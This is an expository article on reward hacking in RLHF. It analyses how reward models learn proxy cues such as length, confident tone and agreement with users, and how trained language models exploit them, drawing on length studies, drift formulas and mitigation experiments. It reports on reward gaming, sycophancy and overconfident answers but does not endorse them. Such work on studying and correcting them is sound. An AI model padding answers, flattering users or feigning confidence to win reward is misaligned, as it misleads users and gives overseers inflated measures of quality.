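# Length exploitation as evidence that language models also exploit less visible features of their reward models

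## How a reward model's mistakes reach the trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers in pairs, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers with high predicted scores. Because the score is only an estimate of what people want, a language model can raise it without giving better answers. The best-documented way of doing so is to write longer answers. Length is also much easier to measure than a confident tone, agreement with the user or persuasiveness, and it is less clear whether language models learn to exploit those features too.

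### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Most later descriptions follow the same pattern. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. In the last stage, which used no human labels, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

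Researchers call the language model in that last stage the policy, and the version from just before that stage the reference policy. People's judgement reaches the policy in this stage only through the reward model's scores, which is why the reward model's mistakes matter so much.

RLHF practice has grown more complicated since 2022. Lambert (2025) describes RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers. Developers rarely run the pipeline just once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They keep revising the comparisons and the reward models, and they sometimes have another language model make the comparisons, which is cheap but can pass on that model's biases.

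### How the reward model turns choices into scores

Most reward models rest on a formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices.

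The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change any prediction, so a single score means nothing by itself.

Suppose that longer answers won more often in the comparison data because they contained more information. A reward model can then fit the data by responding to information, to length, or to some mixture of the two, and nothing in the fitting procedure directly distinguishes these possibilities. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this problem is general. Many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and a feature unrelated to quality can be indistinguishable from one that is related to it.

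Annotators also introduce errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stress that a preference label records a judgement somebody made under particular conditions and does not measure quality directly. If annotators' errors are independent and random, they tend to average out as the data grow, but a bias that many annotators share remains, and the reward model learns it. The bias Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, a shift in taste among annotators under sustained stress, is so far a hypothesis, but the distinction between random and shared error does not depend on it.

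### How the policy responds to the scores

Training then looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were improbable under the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the same divergence more heavily.

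This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one (the sign $\propto$ stands for this rescaling). Small scoring errors can therefore have large effects. Suppose two equally good answers were equally likely before training, and the reward model mistakenly scores one of them half a point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 148 times as likely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses an even lower penalty weight, 0.04, in its standard runs. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, so these multiples are not forecasts, but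 they do show the direction of the pressure and how steeply it can rise.

The KL penalty limits all departures from the reference policy, whether they are improvements or the result of the reward model's mistakes.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this as a substitute for a full training run because it takes less compute, and they treat a larger N as stronger optimisation. The substitute is imperfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared the two methods at equal KL distance from the starting model and reports that reinforcement learning was slower both to improve answers and to over-optimise them.

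### One question, four answers

A proxy feature is a property of an answer that correlates with quality in the training data but is not itself quality. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk.

| Kind of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Short and right | About ten minutes. |
| Long and right | Hard-boiling an egg is simple once you know the timing. Lower the egg into boiling water and leave it there for about ten minutes. By then both the white and the yolk will be firm, and you will have a hard-boiled egg. |
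| Confident and wrong | Four minutes exactly. The yolk is always completely solid by then. |
| Hedged and right | I'm not sure, but I think it takes about ten minutes. |

The long answer adds almost nothing to the short one. Over thousands of other questions, though, longer answers may well have been better because they included a step or a useful warning that shorter ones left out. Similarly, a confident tone is some evidence of accuracy, because people who know a subject usually sound surer than people who are guessing.

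A reward model that favors length will rank the long egg answer above the short one, and the user loses a few seconds. If it favors confidence, it may rank the four-minute answer above the hedged one, and the user gets a runny egg. Hedging, meaning wording that expresses uncertainty, helps when the uncertainty is real. On a question this easy it is a small defect, and an annotator who marks it down a little has not made a mistake. Tone is harder to study than length partly because the right amount of confidence depends on whether the answer is true.

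### Annotator preference, reward-model bias and exploitation

Discussions of RLHF often conflate three claims about a proxy feature such as confidence. The first, annotator preference, is that people choose confident answers more often. The second, reward-model bias, is that the reward model scores a confident answer higher than an equally good, less confident one. The third, exploitation, is that training on those scores has made the policy write more confidently without a matching gain in quality.

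Annotators can favour a feature without the reward model becoming biased towards it. For example, they may have chosen confident answers because those answers were more accurate. A reward model that had learned to recognise accuracy would then rank the answers the same way without rewarding a confident tone.

A reward model's scores depend on how strongly annotators prefer an answer as well as how often. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, the habit of siding with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. They prove that annotators can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs while the fitted reward model still scores agreement lower on average. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing answer with each of ten answers that correct the user. Against each of the first nine, they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, but against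 the tenth, they prefer the correction 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points above each of the nine but 4.6 points below the tenth, which puts it about 0.3 points below the average correction.

A reward model can also have a bias that people do not share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to amplify length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, one at a time, while holding the other features roughly constant. Averaged over the five, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

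The human choices in that result came from people the researchers recruited for the study, not from the annotators who had labelled the reward model's training data. In a sample of that training data, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators had picked the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Some of the bias may therefore come from the original annotators. Still, anyone who wants to know what a reward model favours has to test the model, because asking people is not enough.

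The policy may also fail to exploit a bias in the reward model. Optimisation can only shift probability between answers that the policy might give. If the reference policy almost never says that an egg needs four minutes, a reward model that favours confident errors will do very little to make that answer more common. Shapira and colleagues derive this for sycophancy, showing that the shift almost disappears on prompts where the reference policy hardly varies in the feature. A strong KL penalty can also limit the shift. Other features of an answer can outweigh the bias too. If the confident answers to a prompt are wrong, the reward model may subtract more for the error than it adds for the tone, and training will then make the policy less confident on that prompt.

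A feature may stay the same until something else in training changes. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, and the confidence the Llama model stated in its answers stayed at its starting level. It rose when they added a penalty on length.

A change in the policy does not by itself prove anything about the reward model. Answers may have become longer because they contain more information, or more confident because more of them are correct. To establish exploitation, a researcher has to measure the feature before and after training, trace the change to the reward model's scores, and check that quality did not rise to match. This is feasible for length, but for persuasiveness each of these steps is a research problem in itself.

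### Reward gain and win rate

Papers on RLHF usually report progress with two numbers.

Reward gain is the average score of the trained policy's answers minus the average score of the reference policy's answers to the same prompts. The scores usually come from the same reward model that the policy was trained against. If that model overvalues length, the gain includes any increase in score that came from writing more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave an early demonstration of the problem. It trained policies to summarise text under varying degrees of pressure towards a high score, then asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse.

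Win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answers to another's, so 50% means a draw. The judge may be a person or another language model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their human labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a few worked examples in its prompt, because a win rate depends on both systems. Singhal and colleagues instead used twelve simulated annotators running on OpenAI's models, and warned that these might have a length bias of their own.

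A win rate can reveal errors that a reward gain cannot, provided that the judge does not share the reward model's biases. In one experiment by Singhal and colleagues, on questions calling for long answers, training raised the average reward model score by 0.82 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons, but simulated annotators preferred the trained policy only 58% of the time. The reward model therefore seems to have overestimated the improvement, although the comparison is rough because an average lead does not translate exactly into an average probability, and the simulated annotators are not the people whose choices the reward model had learned.

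### From length to features nobody counted

Models that exploited length may also have exploited features that nobody measured. A program can measure a text's length without error, but it can't do the same for agreement or tone. Shapira and colleagues note that a user's stance is often implicit and that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, so any automatic detector of agreement will make mistakes. The lack of reports that models exploited such features is therefore weak evidence that they didn't.

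Length may just be the easiest exploited feature to count, in which case the same preference comparisons, reward model fitting and policy optimisation have probably changed other features too. Alternatively, length may be a special case, because every response has a length and a policy can increase it almost at will. Its exploitation would then be weak evidence that policies also exploit confidence, agreement or persuasiveness.

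## What was measured about length

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but most of them dismissed this as a side effect of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried to work out how much of RLHF's apparent success came from the extra length. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three public datasets of comparisons:

- WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. People chose the better answer.
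- Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, of which the researchers used 100,000. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
- RLCD has 40,000 comparisons from conversations. A language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote under a prompt designed to make it less helpful counts as the worse one.

A reward model and then a policy were trained on each dataset. The policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

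Some of that growth was padding. When asked why adults don't roll off the bed, the starting model for WebGPT gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy gave seven, bringing in discomfort, injury, medical conditions and medication before concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But when asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the starting model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy's answer was longer but also better, because it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails before going through all the wrong options at length.

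### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of those differences:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, counting both models, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in the bin.

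Suppose there are two length bins. Before training, short answers score 0 on average, long answers score 1, and 20% of answers are long, so the overall average is 0.2. Training raises the average reward in each bin by 0.1 and increases the share of long answers to 80%. The new overall average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.9. The average has risen by 0.7, but the non-length reward gain is 0.1, a seventh of the total. The other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often.

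The real figures were as follows. The last row comes from a second set of runs with a KL penalty three times as heavy.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 27.2% | 53.4% |
| Non-length share, heavier KL penalty | 15.1% | 19.1% | 56.5% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is the most striking number in the study and probably the least reliable. Training had lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained enough answers from both models to compare. The heavier penalty kept the average answer down to 120 tokens, which made the comparison fairer, and the non-length share was 15.1%, which is still low. The share on Stack was high partly because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length the experiment allowed, so the policy had little room to gain reward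 by writing more.

Non-length reward gain also doesn't measure quality. If longer answers are better because they contain more information, the calculation still assigns that improvement to length. A policy that learned to sound more confident without writing more would increase its non-length reward gain even if its answers were no better.

### Length as the only reward

In the next experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and scored each answer by its length alone:

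$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Another method, included for comparison, samples eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest. The table gives each method's average answer length in tokens and its win rate over the starting model, as judged by simulated annotators.

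| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

A reward that contained no information about truth, relevance or clarity did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. This reflects poorly on the reward models, and it means that a win rate of 58% doesn't prove a reward model has learned what people want.

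On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers (bottom row) was longer on average than an answer from the policy trained on length, yet it did little or no better with the simulated annotators than an ordinary answer from the starting model. A preference for long answers therefore can't easily explain the improvement from training on length, which must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under the reference policy, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy may have learned to write more descriptively instead. Most of the improvement on these two datasets disappeared when they removed the penalty, but they didn't test which features of the answers had changed.

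### From a slight tilt to a strong correlation

The reward models favored longer answers much more consistently than their training data did. The table shows how often the preferred answer in the training data was the longer one, and the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues computed this correlation among eight answers to each prompt and averaged it over prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
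|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

The WebGPT data had the weakest tilt towards long answers, but its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length. Both can be true because a correlation measures how consistently scores follow length, not how many points the extra length adds. If a reward model learns little else from the data, even a small bonus for length will account for most of the differences between its scores. This seems to have happened with the WebGPT reward model, which predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time.

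To see how this happened, the researchers followed individual comparisons through five passes of reward-model training. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and averaged the difference over the last four passes. A large positive average means the reward model was confidently right, a large negative one means it was confidently wrong, and one near zero means it barely distinguished the two answers. Most comparisons were near zero.

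Singhal and colleagues then checked how often the preferred answer was the longer one at each level of the reward model's confidence. Where the model was confidently right, the preferred answer was usually longer. Where it was confidently wrong, the preferred answer was usually shorter, so the model had wrongly favored the longer one. They infer that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy comparisons in which the longer answer is the preferred one. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, the dataset with the smallest non-length reward gain.

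Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in a newer model family. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, they trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-7B on data in which the preferred answer was longer 58% of the time. Its accuracy was 80% when people had preferred the longer answer and 59% when they had preferred the shorter one. After the researchers corrected for length, these figures were 71% and 67%, but overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. A developer choosing between the two reward models by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the more biased one.

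These correlations don't prove that length itself caused the higher scores. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) tested this more directly in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers at different lengths while keeping the meaning the same, then scored the rewrites with a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter language model. In 47% of about 50,000 pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed the reward model's original choice. The rate for ordinary data is probably lower, because the sample included only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. The test also depends on GPT-4o-mini preserving the meaning, which the researchers checked with an automatic classifier.

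When Kim and colleagues also trained policies against an uncorrected reward model, average length barely changed (2,061 before and 2,048 after), perhaps because the starting model already wrote long answers. Training against a corrected reward model reduced it to 1,118.

### Attempts to remove the effect

If the reward model favors longer answers because they win more often in its training data, balancing the data might remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. They also tried two other changes to the data. One added pairs in which an answer to the question beat an answer to a different question. The other kept only comparisons on which an earlier reward model had shown low confidence.

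They made four further changes to policy training: a heavier KL penalty, a rescaling of the rewards, a direct penalty on length, and a rule that dropped answers above a certain length. The table gives each policy's average length in tokens and its win rate against the standard policy, so a rate below 50% means it did worse than the standard policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
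| Standard policy | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Heavier KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long answers dropped | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Pairs with off-topic answers added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence comparisons only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

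A dash means that the study gives no result. In four of the five cases, the reward did not rise during training.

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards eliminated most of the extra length and barely lowered the win rate. The same change lowered it by nine points on RLCD. The length penalty worked on only one dataset, where it lowered the win rate by six points. All four changes to policy training led to lower rewards than standard training, and wherever they worked, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

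Balancing the data had the most varied results. On WebGPT, it eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because the model had almost nothing besides length to base its predictions on. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured long answers overall. Balancing worked on Stack, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and the policy beat the standard one 57% of the time. Technical questions may offer a reward model more to learn besides length.

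Adding off-topic answers reduced the reward model's correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. However, a weaker correlation does not guarantee that the policy will write less. The RLCD policy trained with this reward model wrote longer answers than the standard policy (112 tokens versus 94).

At about the same time, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a second, smaller reward model alongside the main one, so that the smaller model would pick up crude patterns such as length and the main model would learn the rest. They then discarded the smaller model and trained the policy against the main one. In one of their setups, standard training increased the average answer length from 513 to 689, while the new method produced an average of 586. The researchers say the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it.

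### What limits the study

Singhal and colleagues did not check their simulated judges against human ones. Shen and colleagues used both human and simulated judges, although with few samples. In all three of their comparisons, the simulated judges gave the new method a win rate two to eight points higher than people did. People still preferred the new method to standard training 57% of the time, but they preferred it to the starting model only 54% of the time, which raises the possibility that standard training had not improved on the starting model.

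The models were small, and a larger reward model might have learned more than length. As a check, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with 13 billion parameters and found them only slightly more accurate. But these were less than twice the size of the original models, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies train on private data.

All three datasets concern helpfulness, and for many questions a longer answer is more helpful, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the extra length was useful. The results also depend on what the annotators were asked to judge. When the researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead, its correlation with length was about −0.3, and training against it did not lengthen the answers, since refusals are usually short. The policy's answers did eventually begin to look strange, and the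 researchers took this as a sign that harmlessness training has shallow features of its own, but they didn't measure them.

### Later results with other methods and models

Length exploitation doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, by making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. It still has an implicit reward, which comes from solving the formula for the ideal policy for $r$ and leaving out a constant that depends only on the prompt:

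$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the cause. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7, a difference of about 5%, but the trained policy wrote answers roughly twice as long.

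Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers from the trained policy. So the bias appeared mainly on the answers that optimisation produces, which are unlike those in the training data. A test on held-out comparisons from the same dataset could easily have missed it.

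The researchers also tracked the policy during training. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, its answers nearly doubled in length and its win rate peaked. Further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate above that peak. When they added a length term to the objective, the win rate rose more slowly but for longer, and ended higher than without the term. They suspect that ordinary DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler features, but they measured win rate using GPT-4 as the judge, which also favours long answers.

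Newer reward models have not eliminated the problem. Developers now train some of them specifically to ignore length, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds a correlation of about 0.27 between length and reward in one such model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters against a recent reward model and tested them on the benchmarks Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval. Length is again in tokens.

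| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| 4B, standard training | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| 4B, reward scaled by length | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| 8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| 8B, standard training | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| 8B, reward scaled by length | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Standard training at least doubled the length of the answers. For the smaller model, the two benchmarks even disagree about whether it helped.

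The correction in the third and sixth rows worked better than those of 2023. Li and colleagues multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward lets a policy earn points by writing something short and bad. Multiplication largely prevents this, because a low reward stays low however short the answer is. With this change, the larger model gained more than 15 points on Arena-Hard-Auto while its answers stayed about as long as before.

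In this newer setup, almost none of the benchmark improvement required longer answers. The very low non-length shares that Singhal and colleagues reported probably reflect the weak reward models of 2023 more than RLHF in general. The policy will still use length if nothing stops it, but length no longer seems to be the only thing a policy can learn from a reward model. Token counts can't show whether the rest of the improvement is quality or some other feature that the benchmarks reward.

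### Why length was easy to catch

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. It may well be, but it is also the form researchers can detect most easily.

Singhal and colleagues needed an exact length for every answer in all their main experiments. They used these lengths to sort answers into bins, balance the comparisons, pick the longest of eight answers and serve directly as a reward. A program could count the length of every answer at almost no cost, while verdicts from their simulated annotators cost about $3.50 per 100 answers.

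## The case that length is one exploited feature among several

Length is so cheap to count that researchers would probably have noticed its exploitation whether or not policies were exploiting other features too. The argument that they were runs as follows:

1. Human comparisons are noisy, and reward models fitted to them mostly learn the easiest cues.
2. Length is one of several easy cues that go with people's preferences. Others include a confident tone, agreement with the user and tidy formatting.
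3. Training moves the policy towards whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone measures it.
4. Researchers mostly find the exploited features that they can count.
5. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, and policies have probably exploited other features that nobody counted.

This version is a reconstruction. Several papers argue for one or two of the steps, but apparently none argues for all five.

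Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models capture only shallow aspects of human preferences and that easy features like length can dominate these models. They say they chose length because it was the most prevalent such feature, and that their approach would work for others. But they measured only length in their main experiments, so their data don't establish the general conclusion. They also don't claim that policies exploited confidence or agreement.

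*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) similarly argues that raters prefer polished, complete answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so training rewards confident fluency regardless of truth. The paper is conceptual and offers no new measurements. In one of its examples, a commercial model gave an exact time for Tokyo, then replied when challenged that it had no access to real-time data. The example shows overconfidence but not its source, since the model may have picked up the habit from ordinary text before any human feedback.

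### Easy cues in noisy comparisons

A preference label records which answer somebody preferred "but not why" (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026). A reward model can therefore learn a tendency in the judgements without anyone knowing what causes it.

A reward model won't necessarily absorb many such tendencies, because during fitting a second cue improves the predictions only if it carries information that the first one lacks. The finding that confident predictions mostly followed length could mean that reward models tend to pick up easy cues in general, or that learning length kept them from learning other cues.

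The number of easy cues probably varies a lot between datasets. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the reward model did little better than chance on WebGPT, but it was still right 61.9% of the time on Stack, so it had learned something besides length there. Accuracy alone can't show whether it had learned to recognize quality or a second shallow cue.

Researchers can sometimes detect shortcuts without knowing in advance what they are. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that score answers about images. A reward model that sees only the text should struggle to tell which answer describes the image correctly, yet text-only models were suspiciously accurate. In one dataset, reward models had learned to associate descriptions unrelated to the question with bad answers, a feature few people would have thought to measure. This test is less clean for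 ordinary text answers, because researchers can't remove the information needed to judge quality while leaving the shortcuts in place.

*One Bias After Another* provides more direct evidence. It tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found that they preferred the style of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers. This supports the claim that length is one bias among several, at least in reward models. Policies may or may not learn to exploit the other biases during optimisation.

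### How optimisation moves a feature

Let $f(x,y)$ be the amount of some feature in answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The ideal policy weights each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The feature's drift, meaning its average under the ideal policy minus its average under the reference policy, is therefore:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(f,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(f,r)}{\beta}$$

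Both covariances are over the reference policy's answers to a single prompt. A covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. The approximation on the right holds when differences in score are small compared with $\beta$, because $e^t$ is close to $1+t$ for small $t$.

Shapira and colleagues prove the exact version for any bounded feature and then apply it to sycophancy. Neither version depends on whether anyone has measured the feature. If confident answers tend to score higher, the ideal policy is more confident than the reference policy, even if nobody can measure confidence.

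They also prove a version for best-of-N sampling:

$$\text{drift} \;=\; N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(f,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. With $N=1$ there is no selection, so the drift is zero. As $N$ grows, the result depends more on the highest-scoring answers. Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so doubling every score changes nothing, whereas in KL-penalised training it has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

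These formulas are the strongest part of the argument, but they describe drift, which is not always exploitation. They use a feature's covariance with the whole score, so a feature can drift because it covaries with whatever part of the score tracks real quality.

The approximation can also get the direction wrong when optimisation is strong. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are confident and half are hedged, and every hedged answer scores 0. Of the confident answers, 99% score −0.1 and 1% score 3, so their average is −0.07, slightly below the hedged answers. Under light optimisation, with $\beta = 10$, the share of confident answers falls to 49.8%. Under stronger optimisation it rises, to 52% with $\beta = 1$ and 83% with $\beta = 0.5$, because the few answers that score 3 become much more likely. Shapira and colleagues give a general counterexample of this kind. A test under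 light optimisation could therefore miss a feature that the policy exploits heavily later.

### An example with length and confidence

Suppose an answer has two features, length and confidence. Each has a normal distribution under the reference policy and is measured in standard deviations from its average. The reward model's score is:

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{length} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

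Let the correlation between the two features be −0.4, because longer answers have more room for hedging, and let $\beta = 1$. Then:

$$\text{length drift} = 0.5 + (-0.4)(0.3) = 0.38$$

$$\text{confidence drift} = 0.3 + (-0.4)(0.5) = 0.10$$

Training shifts each feature according to the reward model's weight on that feature and its weight on the other. Here the two effects oppose each other, so confidence drifts only about a quarter as far as length, even though its weight is more than half as large. After training, the average answer is longer than 65% of the reference policy's answers but more confident than only 54% of them. A researcher would easily notice the change in length but might well miss the change in confidence.

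If the weight on confidence were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the policy's confidence would not drift, even though the reward model would still reward it. So stable confidence in a policy is poor evidence that its reward model is unbiased, because a penalty on length could still cause confidence to rise.

How far each feature drifts depends on the correlation between them as much as on their weights. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, confidence would drift by 0.30. With a correlation of +0.4, confidence would drift by 0.50 and length by 0.62.

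The example assumes that the score is a weighted sum of normally distributed features. Under those assumptions, the drift formula is exact for every $\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues show this for a similar construction, which they say is not meant as an empirical model of RLHF. Real answers, however, can't be arbitrarily long or confident. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a length drift of 3.8 standard deviations, which would make the average answer longer than almost anything the reference policy writes. A real reward model might score such answers quite differently. The example also leaves out quality.

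### What researchers chose to count

Studies of reward-model bias often begin with features that a short program can extract. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five style biases, chosen because earlier work or its own experiments had shown that models use them. Each needs a numerical measure, such as the number of characters for length or the number of line breaks for paragraphs. The surface features in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) include length, the number of words in capitals, and refusals, which a program identifies by searching for set phrases. Such features are reasonable choices for an experiment, but relying on them has left researchers knowing far more about how reward models respond to line breaks than about how they respond to persuasiveness.

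Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none measured how confident the trained policy's answers were. If such a study finds no remaining bias, that result applies only to the features the researchers included.

The two-feature example shows roughly how much harder confidence is to study than length. To have an 80% chance of detecting the length drift of 0.38 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 110 answers from each model. Detecting the confidence drift of 0.10 takes about 1,600, even with a perfect measure of confidence. If a language model rates confidence and its ratings correlate at only 0.5 with actual confidence, the number rises to about 6,300.

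Rating both sets of 6,300 answers would cost about $440 at the price Singhal and colleagues paid for simulated verdicts. A bigger obstacle than cost is that a judge's errors may not be random. If the judge wrongly rates fluent writing as confident, collecting more answers will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

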